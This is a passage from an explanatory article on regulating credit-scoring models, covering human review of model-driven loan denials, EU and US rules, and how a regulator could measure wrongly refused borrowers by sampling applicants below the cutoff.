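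The result would be better if people with a good explanation were more likely to ask for a review. But confident or well-advised people may also ask more often, whatever their credit risk, and many others will not know that a model was involved. The rules also set few standards for the quality of a review. A reviewer who gets only the file the model used may do no better than the model, as the experiment with American loan specialists suggests.

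### Whether lenders have to measure false denials

None of these rules requires a lender to estimate how many good borrowers it refuses. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their systems are and to use sufficiently representative data. But it does not require lenders to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, so developers may have little except approved loans to test on.

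American lenders must report many mortgage applications, including those they refuse, and from January 2028 a CFPB rule will require them to collect data on small-business applications. These records help regulators count refusals and compare groups, but they do not show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

A regulator that wanted to measure false denials could ask large lenders to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive would limit how far below the cutoff lenders could go, because the assessment must still indicate that each borrower is likely to repay. An applicant with a 20% chance of default may meet that test and still be unprofitable for a lender that breaks even at 16.7%. An applicant with a 60% chance would fail the test, so a legal sample could measure false denials near the cutoff but not among the applicants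 whom the model rates worst.
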